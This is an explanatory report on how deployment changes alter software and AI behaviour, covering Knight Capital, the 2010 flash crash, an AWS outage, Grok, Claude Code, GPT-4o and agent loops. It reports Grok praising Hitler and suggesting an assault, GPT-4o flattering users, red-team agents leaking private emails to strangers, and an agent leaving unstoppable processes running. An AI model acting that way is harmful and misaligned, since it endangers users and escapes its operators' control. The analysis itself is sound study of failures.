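If two versions of a program interpret the same flag differently, both receive a valid value, so neither will normally report an error. Using a new flag is safer than reusing an old one because an out-of-date program will either ignore the flag or reject the order, and a rejected order is much easier to notice than one carried out incorrectly.

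Dormant code is also dangerous because engineers who change a program usually test the functions that people use, so a change can break an unused function without anyone noticing. The 2005 change apparently damaged only Power Peg, and no order reached the damaged code for seven years. Installing the new version in stages did not reveal the damage either. The exchange's programme had not yet begun, so presumably no live order carried the flag during those days.

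Knight had already lost money through another deployment difference. After a disaster-recovery exercise in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only an exact repetition, without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

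### A volume setting in the flash crash

No program is known to have run the wrong code in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices had been falling since the morning on news of the Greek debt crisis. That afternoon, the main indices dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traces the sudden drop to the market for E-Mini futures contracts. Their value follows the S&P 500 share index, and each was worth a little over $50,000 at the time.

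At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the firm, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Barclays Capital supplied the selling program and Waddell & Reed chose its settings, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). With those settings, the program aimed for 9 per cent of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

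The same firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, placing some orders by hand and others through programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, an average of fewer than 250 a minute, compared with twenty minutes on 6 May, an average of 3,750 a minute.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought many of the first contracts. Together, these firms seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts. After building up about 3,300, they sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in total, a third of the market's volume. The selling program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers may not yet have bought the contracts it had already sold.

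The fast traders then began to pass contracts among themselves. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9 per cent setting, a volume of 27,000 contracts means selling another 2,430 in the next minute. Volume served as a sign that the market could take more, but almost none of this volume came from traders who wanted to keep what they bought.

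The selling program and the other traders formed a feedback loop, whose strength depended on how often each contract changed hands. Suppose the program sells one extra contract. If nobody trades it again, volume rises by one and the program sells an extra 0.09 of a contract in the next minute, so the effect dies out. If the contract changes hands twelve times within the minute, the program sells an extra 12 × 0.09, or 1.08, and the effect grows. The threshold for growth is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about eleven trades per contract. This is a simplification, and the loop's actual strength can't be calculated from the market's totals, because much of the volume had other causes. Still, if the program had been limited to 250 contracts a minute, higher volume could not have made it sell any faster once it reached that rate.

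The E-Mini fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes and another 1.7 per cent in fifteen seconds. Buy orders waiting in the market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trades for five seconds, while the exchange still accepted new orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after sudden price moves so that staff could check the data. This was prudent for each firm, but so many paused or withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Firms required to offer a price at all times used placeholder offers that they never expected anyone to accept, some as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. Orders to buy or sell at any available price were then matched with these offers. More than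 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price, but over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from it, and the exchanges cancelled them.

Pausing therefore had opposite effects in the two markets. The pause in the E-Mini applied to everyone and gave buyers time to return. In shares, each firm paused on its own while sellers' orders kept arriving.

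### Disagreement about the cause of the crash

CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-Mini trades, objected to the emphasis on a single sale. It called the sale a legitimate way to reduce risk and noted that it made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume (CME Group, 2010). The seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. The regulators' own figures support this last point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m.

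However, the share of volume is a poor measure of the sale's effect when much of that volume is the same contracts moving back and forth. The CFTC and SEC also counted longer-term traders' net sales and purchases. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the net sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts and the net buyers bought about 50,000. The selling program sold 35,000, more than the gap of about 30,000. Without the program, selling and buying would have been roughly in balance if everyone else had acted the same way. That is a large assumption, because falling prices lead other people to sell.

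The figure of less than 5 per cent may result from the setting. The program aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled within a minute, its share of current trading would fall to about 4.5 per cent. CME Group, which had an interest in showing that its market worked, described the volume target as a way to adapt to the market's capacity. The CFTC and SEC disagreed, concluding that in turbulent conditions high volume is not a reliable sign that buyers are available.

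A 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that fast traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants. For the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account's E-Mini trades on 6 May and the three days before. The fast traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. All short-term intermediaries combined never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

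If that is right, testing the fast traders' programs on data from 3 to 5 May would have shown the same behaviour as in the crash, and nobody would have seen a problem. The deployment difference was in the programs' surroundings. The study does not independently confirm the regulators' account, though, because the CFTC and SEC drew on an early version and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

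Researchers disagree about what the selling program did. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the market-data company Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that would execute immediately. If so, its orders stayed on the market until buyers accepted them, which put less direct pressure on prices. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available. A third group found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile.

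In April 2015, the prosecution of the trader Navinder Singh Sarao for spoofing raised another possible cause. Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. CME Group (2015) responded that its analysis and the regulators' had both found that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the joint report, in which buying first collapses in the E-Mini. Fake sell orders could have frightened buyers away and so made the real sale more damaging, but the evidence does not show how far prices would have fallen with only the fake orders or only the real sale.

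The earlier, slower sale suggests that the volume setting mattered, but the comparison is not controlled. The two sales also differed in how much of the work people did by hand, and the market was already under stress on 6 May.

### A delayed process at Amazon Web Services

Timing alone triggered the AWS outage. The domain name system (DNS) converts a name into the numerical address a computer needs to connect. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the DNS entry for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, became empty in the Northern Virginia region, so customers and other AWS services could no longer open connections to the database there.

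AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the company keeps these entries up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run in separate groups of data centres so that work can continue if one copy fails. An Enactor checks that a plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts applying the plan. It then works through a list of DNS names, retrying whenever another Enactor is busy with the same name.

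That night, one Enactor fell far behind. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the delay in a talk, available as a machine transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each Enactor must get a lock before it changes a name, so that only one works on that name at a time. The delayed Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, which was very unusual, and waited between attempts while the others moved on. The table shows the sequence with invented plan numbers.

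| Step | What happened | Plan in force for DynamoDB's main name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, then gets delayed | 109 |
| 2 | The Planner produces many more plans, and Enactor B applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Enactor A finally applies plan 110, relying on its old check | 110 |
| 4 | Enactor B's clean-up deletes very old plans, including 110 | none |

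This was a race condition. If Enactor A had applied plan 110 before Enactor B applied plan 145, the newer plan would have replaced the older one. If the clean-up had run later, another new plan might have replaced 110 first. AWS used the same setup in every region, and Howard said that the race could have happened in any of them at any time. It happened only in Northern Virginia, which is good evidence that timing decided the outcome.

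The next plan should have filled the empty entry. But each update also had to record the previously active plan so that engineers could roll back to it. Because that plan had been deleted, the software tried to record a plan that no longer existed, and the update failed. No Enactor could complete an update, so people had to repair the entry by hand.

### Why recovery took longer than the repair

AWS engineers identified DNS as the source within fifty minutes. According to Howard, his team received hundreds of alarms, one of which pointed directly to the cause but got lost among the others. Staff at Knight had missed a warning because nobody treated it as an alarm. Many of the AWS team's repair tools also relied on the Enactor, which had failed. Engineers restored the DNS entries by 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next fifteen minutes as their computers discarded stored copies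 of the empty answer.

The main fault lasted less than three hours, but AWS dates the end of the disruption to 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. Much of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program keeps a temporary claim, called a lease, on each physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

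When the database returned, the management program tried to restore all the leases at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it processes 1,000 attempts a minute in order of arrival, and each attempt expires after five minutes. If 4,000 machines need a lease, it finishes in four minutes. If 20,000 need one, it restores 5,000 before the other 15,000 attempts expire. Retries for those machines join the queue behind the expired attempts and also expire before their turn. If the program keeps processing expired attempts, it can stay busy indefinitely without restoring another lease. AWS describes this kind of collapse, for which it had no established procedure. From 4:14 a.m., engineers limited new requests and restarted the machines running the program, which emptied the queues. The leases were back by 5:28.

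As EC2 recovered, another program fell behind in sending network settings to the new virtual servers, so some started without a working connection. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, included these servers in their health checks. The checks failed even where the equipment was sound, so the system removed healthy capacity and restored it after the next successful check. This repeated switching overloaded the checking system, which led to larger automatic removals. Engineers turned off those removals at 9:36 a.m. to restore the healthy capacity.

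The AWS support site moved to another region as planned, but one of its safeguards failed. The site was designed to bypass an account-data system if that system gave no successful response. Instead, the system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had corrected the race condition. It also promised a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove, a new test of the lease-recovery process, and controls that slow incoming work when a queue grows.

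### What each part was doing correctly

Much of the software involved was doing its job at the moment of failure:

| Case | Working as intended | Departure from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Seven servers processed the new orders, and another system recorded which orders were complete | The eighth server had old code with a broken function |
| Flash crash | The selling program followed its volume target, fast traders kept their holdings small, and firms' systems paused at preset limits | None in the regulators' account |
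| AWS | Enactor B applied the newest plan, and its clean-up deleted a very old one | The Enactor's code differed from its original design in small details |

Knight's fault was an implementation error. The eighth server had the wrong files before trading began, and the SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have averted the loss. Once trading started, a simple comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have caught the fault, even if nobody knew about Power Peg, because 212 orders should not produce millions.

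The flash crash arose from the interaction between the selling program and other traders, so neither inspecting the program nor testing it against recorded trades would have revealed it. A simulation in which traders responded to the program's sales might have shown the feedback. A simpler check, which requires no theory of how other traders will behave, would have been to calculate how fast the program could sell on a very busy day. If the market traded 30,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 2,700 a minute at its setting, more than ten times the rate of the earlier sale.

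The AWS failure combined an implementation error with an interaction that happened only in a rare order of events. Howard said an ordinary test might run a million times without producing it. Engineers can instead build a formal model, a mathematical description of the states a system can reach, and have a computer search it for sequences that break a rule, such as one that forbids deleting the plan in use. His team built one for this system only after the outage and found that the original design was correct, so a model made at the start would not necessarily have prevented the failure. The team found the critical differences only when it compared the model with the running code, using Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to help.

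## How do small changes alter a deployed chatbot?

Chatbots also run differently from their design when someone changes the software around them. A trained language model is a set of numbers that stays fixed unless its developer trains it further. But users reach it through several layers of software and hardware that the operator may change every week.

When a user sends a message, the application assembles the text that the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before any user speaks, then adds the conversation so far and any posts, documents or search results that the task needs. A router sends the request to one of many servers, where the serving software groups it with other people's requests into a batch. The server's chips run the model on the whole batch at once, calculating the probability of every possible next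 token (a word or part of a word) for each request. The software chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

A change at any of these steps can alter the answer even when the model stays the same. Most of the evidence comes from the operators, who hold the logs and choose what to publish, although outsiders have recorded some of the effects.

### Old instructions for Grok

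Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies on the social network X when a user types "@grok". On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, according to Jewish Insider, gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the model. From about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the updated code added disused instructions to the text the model read. In the full statement, reposted on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI lists eleven instructions and says it disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July.

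xAI identified three lines as responsible by removing instructions and testing the results. The lines told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Matching the tone of a thread does no harm when the thread is polite, but it led the bot to join in when a thread contained hate speech. The outcome depended on the users' posts as well as the instructions.

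xAI says that before it connects a new model to the bot, it tests the whole system against the range of personas found on X. The statement doesn't say whether the July update went through those tests, and a change to the surrounding code, with no new model, may well have bypassed them. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake by leaving disused code on live servers, where a later change reactivated it.

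The best evidence for xAI's explanation is that, by its account, no other service using its models misbehaved. The company also told lawmakers in August that it had not altered the model's parameters or training data. If so, the added text was probably necessary for the outburst, but it may not have been the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which xAI's statement does not mention. According to News From The States, Musk wrote that his team had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model.

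Both explanations could be true, since instructions can bring out material a model learned in training. Giving the same eleven instructions to another company's model would help separate the two causes, but xAI's statement reports no such test.

Grok had also produced Holocaust denial in May 2025, which xAI attributed to an "unauthorized modification". In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), senators pointed out that xAI had responded by promising to block unreviewed changes to the prompts. Less than two months later, unwanted instructions reached the model through other code. Reviewing edits to the prompt would miss text that a program adds afterwards, so an operator also needs to check the complete text that reaches the model.

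### Three changes to Claude Code

Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become worse. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March, it lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, because at the higher setting the model sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the option more visible. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

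The second change had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it took each step. From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. If a returning programmer asked for three edits in a row, then by the third request the conversation would still contain the first edit but not the reasoning behind it. The agent became forgetful and repetitive. Users probably also reached their usage limits faster, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the copies that Anthropic stores to save computation.

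This error got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the error on 10 April. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

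On 16 April, Anthropic changed the system prompt to limit the model to 25 words between uses of a tool and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic withdrew the limit after four days and said it had done harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. The company had already noticed that the newest model's wordiness helped it with hard problems, so limiting its words could plausibly make its work worse.

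Some outside evidence comes from Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses, according to InfoQ (2026). She found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ considers these symptoms close to Anthropic's account, though the account does not confirm everything she reported. Her audit makes it unlikely that users merely imagined the decline, but it can't show how much each change contributed.

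### Separate improvements to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and expected the effect to be fairly subtle. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause this.

During part of its training, the model writes answers and the developer scores them with several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on each signal's weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives a balanced answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a signal for user approval gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a quarter of the total weight, the balanced answer scores higher, at 0.6 to 0.525. If it has half, the flattering answer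 scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.6. Two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight to approval would therefore look harmless when tested separately but would produce flattery together.

OpenAI's update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It did not publish a measurement of how much each change contributed.

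The results of tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched it anyway. The user trial was a poor way to detect a model that pleased people too much, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

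OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the old model, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

A setting can also affect training, and its effects can persist after it is removed. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, one reward signal favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and this habit, though trivial, spread beyond users who had chosen that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never included it but mentioned such creatures more often than its predecessor, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains. OpenAI then added an instruction to its programming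 tool Codex to curb the habit.

### Requests on the wrong servers

A model can give worse answers even if its training and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equal quality on all of them.

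On 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to the wrong servers, which were configured for a forthcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. Far fewer requests were misrouted on other companies' platforms, with a peak of 0.18 per cent on Amazon Bedrock.

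About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had a much worse experience because the router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Suppose 1,000 users each send ten requests, and 16 per cent of all requests go to the wrong type of server. If the router chose a server independently for each request, about 825 users would get at least one degraded answer. If it always kept users on their first server, 160 would get ten degraded answers each and the other 840 would get none.

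Ordinary benchmarks could easily miss the original fault. If a model normally answers 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points. Misrouting 0.8 per cent of the questions would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if every misrouted answer were wrong.

Anthropic also explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage in tests, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had trouble. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic has since promised continuous quality tests on the live system, where a routing error can show up. It says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders can't verify this from the postmortem.

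### A repair that exposed another fault

The other two faults were in the software that chose tokens on Google's TPU chips. A faulty setting introduced on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some operations stored probabilities with fewer digits than others, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

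The workaround had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the serving software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Any mistakes should have been limited to the least probable of these, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations the method returned completely wrong results. As in the photo-captioning experiment by Nushi and colleagues, correcting one part made the final output worse.

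The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The company switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

### Different answers to the same question

Batch size can change a chatbot's answer even when every part works correctly. Chatbots usually choose at random among likely tokens, and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often does not. Such variation between runs on the same input is called nondeterminism. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces it mainly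 to the way computers add numbers.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

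A language model performs a vast number of such sums, and the batch size can affect the order in which the numbers in each sum are added. When a batch contains many requests, each of the chip's processing cores can calculate whole sums for different requests. When it contains few, the software may split one request's sum among several cores and combine the parts, to avoid leaving cores idle. The totals for the same question can therefore differ slightly between busy and quiet times, so other users' traffic can change the answer.

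Thinking Machines found that the calculations typically used to generate text give identical results for identical batches, so they don't have the race condition between the chip's cores that many engineers had blamed for inconsistent output. But a user can't control what else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of inconsistent output, and describes the problem in SGLang, a widely available serving program.

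To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a slight change in the model's calculations can reverse which one ranks higher. Each later token depends on the text already written, so the answers diverge further. The experiment counted different wordings rather than errors, and both birthplaces are correct.

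The proposed remedy is to make the calculations batch-invariant, which means adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, if a sum of 1,000 numbers has to be split, the software always cuts it into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, rather than choosing the number of blocks to suit the traffic. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system was slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. The remedy does not guarantee the same answer on a different chip or software version.

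### When another agent reads the answer

A person reading about Feynman would hardly notice whether a chatbot gave his birthplace as "Queens" or "New York City". But if another agent looked up that answer in a table of boroughs, only "Queens" would match a row. The second agent might then act differently, and every later agent would work from the result.

Small probabilities add up over a long chain of steps. If each step independently has the same chance of receiving a different or degraded answer, the chance that this happens at least once is:

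| Chance at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.8% | 7.7% | 33% | 55% |
| 16% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The middle row matches both the initial share of misrouted Claude requests and the share of Feynman answers that used the rarer wording. Real chains will differ from these figures. A router that keeps each session on one server would leave most chains unaffected but damage others at every step. A different answer may also have no effect on later steps. A language-model agent can sometimes correct an earlier mistake, but a simple program that expects an exact word can't.

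None of these operators measured how its fault affected other companies' agents. Apart from Claude Code, the cases concern chatbots that mostly answered people, so the effect on a network of agents is an inference. The Claude Code case is the closest to direct evidence, because the agent relied on its own earlier reasoning and its work got worse when the software deleted that reasoning. Two bots instructed, as Grok was, to match the tone of a post could also keep a hostile exchange going without further human posts.

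Nondeterminism also makes failures between agents harder to investigate. Resending the same request may not reproduce the answer that led to the failure, because the original batch included other users' requests that the investigator can't see. For the same reason, one successful test run is only weak evidence that the system works reliably. An engineer who has saved the exact messages between the agents can at least replay the faulty answer to the agent that received it.

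## What happens when agents have no rule for stopping or waiting?

Two programs that each answer whatever they receive will keep answering each other until something else stops them. An agent therefore needs a rule for stopping. Knight Capital's old trading function lost its stopping rule when the firm moved the counter that the rule relied on. An agent also needs a rule for waiting, so that it does not keep asking for something that is busy. People usually know when to stop or wait from common sense, so both rules are easy to leave out of an agent's instructions.

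### An agent that kept answering the same email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers interacted with six language-model agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, stored memory and a computer's command line. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use Discord, a group-chat service, to talk to its owner, other people and, in some cases, other agents. The agents also managed email accounts. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to review a checklist and act on anything that needs attention.

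The researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly answered messages it had already answered, because the instruction had no stopping condition. The researchers took several days to get the instruction right, first telling the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies and finally restricting it to unread mail.

An agent that checks its inbox every half hour and answers every message each time will send 480 replies a day to the same ten messages. Restricting it to unread mail solves this unless the correspondent is another agent, because every reply then arrives as a new unread message. Two agents that both follow the unread rule and check every half hour would each send 48 messages a day for as long as they ran.

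In a conversation, the loop gain is the average number of new messages that each message triggers. Two agents that always reply have a gain of exactly 1, so their exchange neither grows nor dies out. If each replies to only 60 per cent of messages, the gain is 0.6 and the exchange averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 messages, including the first. If a third agent with the same reply rate joins the channel, each message reaches two others and the gain rises to 1.2. The average number of messages then grows by a fifth in each round, although neither of the original agents has changed its behaviour. If all three always reply, the gain is 2, and a single message leads to 1,024 messages in the tenth round of replies.

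### Four attempts to start a loop

Shapira and colleagues began to study loops after a false alarm. A user had been prompting two agents every few messages to write more, and their owner, who thought the agents were answering each other endlessly, panicked and took one down. The researchers then tried to create a real loop. In four attempts, someone other than the owner gave instructions to an agent called Ash, and a second agent, Flux, took part in two of these.

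Ash handled the simplest task well. When told to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it waited about three minutes, lengthened the intervals between checks, and stopped when the files appeared stable.

The next task was to monitor a file for changes while writing the time of each check into it, so every check would change the file. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced that the set-up was complete. Ash itself did not get caught in a loop, but neither program had a condition for stopping. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that were hard to stop, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

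In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for messages from a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the exchange.

Finally, the researchers told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents turned the conversation into a project and designed a protocol for coordinating. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

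The two versions of the paper give different durations for the exchange. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues reported that it had continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In the revised version, they say it lasted about an hour on 8 February, until the agents shut down their own scheduled jobs, and they no longer give a token count. The shorter figure is more credible because the revised version links to the log entry where the agents stop. Shapira's website for the project also reproduces an email in which Chris Wendler, the owner of Ash and Flux, proposes checking every case study against the logs.

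The correction weakens the most striking claim about the study. An hour is still a long time for a conversation nobody needed, but the agents ended it without help. Even 60,000 tokens would cost only 60 cents at an illustrative $10 per million. The background programs are better evidence of a missing termination condition, because Ash had information that such programs would be hard to stop and left them running.

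An agent may also be unable to stop when it tries. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the Discord server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever a new person addressed it. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the software, which gave Ash no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing.

### Was the test unfair to OpenClaw?

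OpenClaw's security guidance assumed that each installation would serve one trusted operator, and it did not support sharing an agent among people who might work against each other. Shapira and colleagues concede that they did not follow this guidance, and they call their set-up "homebrewed". They also gave the agents unrestricted command-line access, which is not the default. According to OpenClaw Report, an unsigned web page, OpenClaw's maintainers also complained that the study lacked a comparison with similar systems.

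The objection is reasonable for the study's security results, in which strangers persuaded agents to hand over private emails, but it is weaker for the loops. The repeated email replies came from an ordinary instruction by the people setting up the agent. Someone other than the owner started the relay, but an owner could have given the same instruction. OpenClaw's more recent guidance also supports group chats and multiple users who trust each other, and a trusted colleague can start a loop by accident.

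The objection partly restates the finding, because sharing the agents among several users was itself a deployment difference, one that OpenClaw makes easy by connecting to services built for groups. The missing comparison is a more serious limitation. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do, and their results can't separate OpenClaw's contribution from that of the models.

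### Conversations that nobody needs

Language models may be especially bad at ending conversations because developers train them to respond helpfully to every message. In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff created a technology company staffed by AI agents. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, he once asked the agents about their weekend, and several of them made up stories about hiking. Ratliff logged off, but the agents kept planning a company outing in the wilderness until they had used up $30 of prepaid credit.

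Two copies of the same chatbot can drift toward particular subjects even when nobody gives them one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes 200 conversations in which two copies of the model talked for 30 turns with minimal instructions, such as being told that they had complete freedom. They almost always turned to the nature of consciousness, and most went on to express gratitude and discuss spiritual themes. Some ended up exchanging emoji or blank messages. One plausible explanation is that each copy tended to agree with the last message and take it slightly further, so a mild shared inclination grew with every turn. Because the researchers fixed the number of turns, the experiment doesn't show how long such conversations would last.

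Physical machines can also respond to each other needlessly. In the summer of 2024, residents near a car park in San Francisco complained that Waymo's driverless taxis were honking at one another, sometimes in the middle of the night. Waymo had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, which helped avoid low-speed collisions in the city. In the car park, the vehicles manoeuvring nearby were other Waymos, so ordinary parking set off the horns. Waymo said it had not anticipated this, and it changed the software.

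According to Waymo, the cars honked at a reversing vehicle and not at another horn, so this was not a true feedback loop. The honking therefore stopped when the cars stopped moving. But the rule had no exception for a place full of the company's own cars. A test with one Waymo in ordinary traffic would have shown only that the horn was useful.

### A queue flooded with requests

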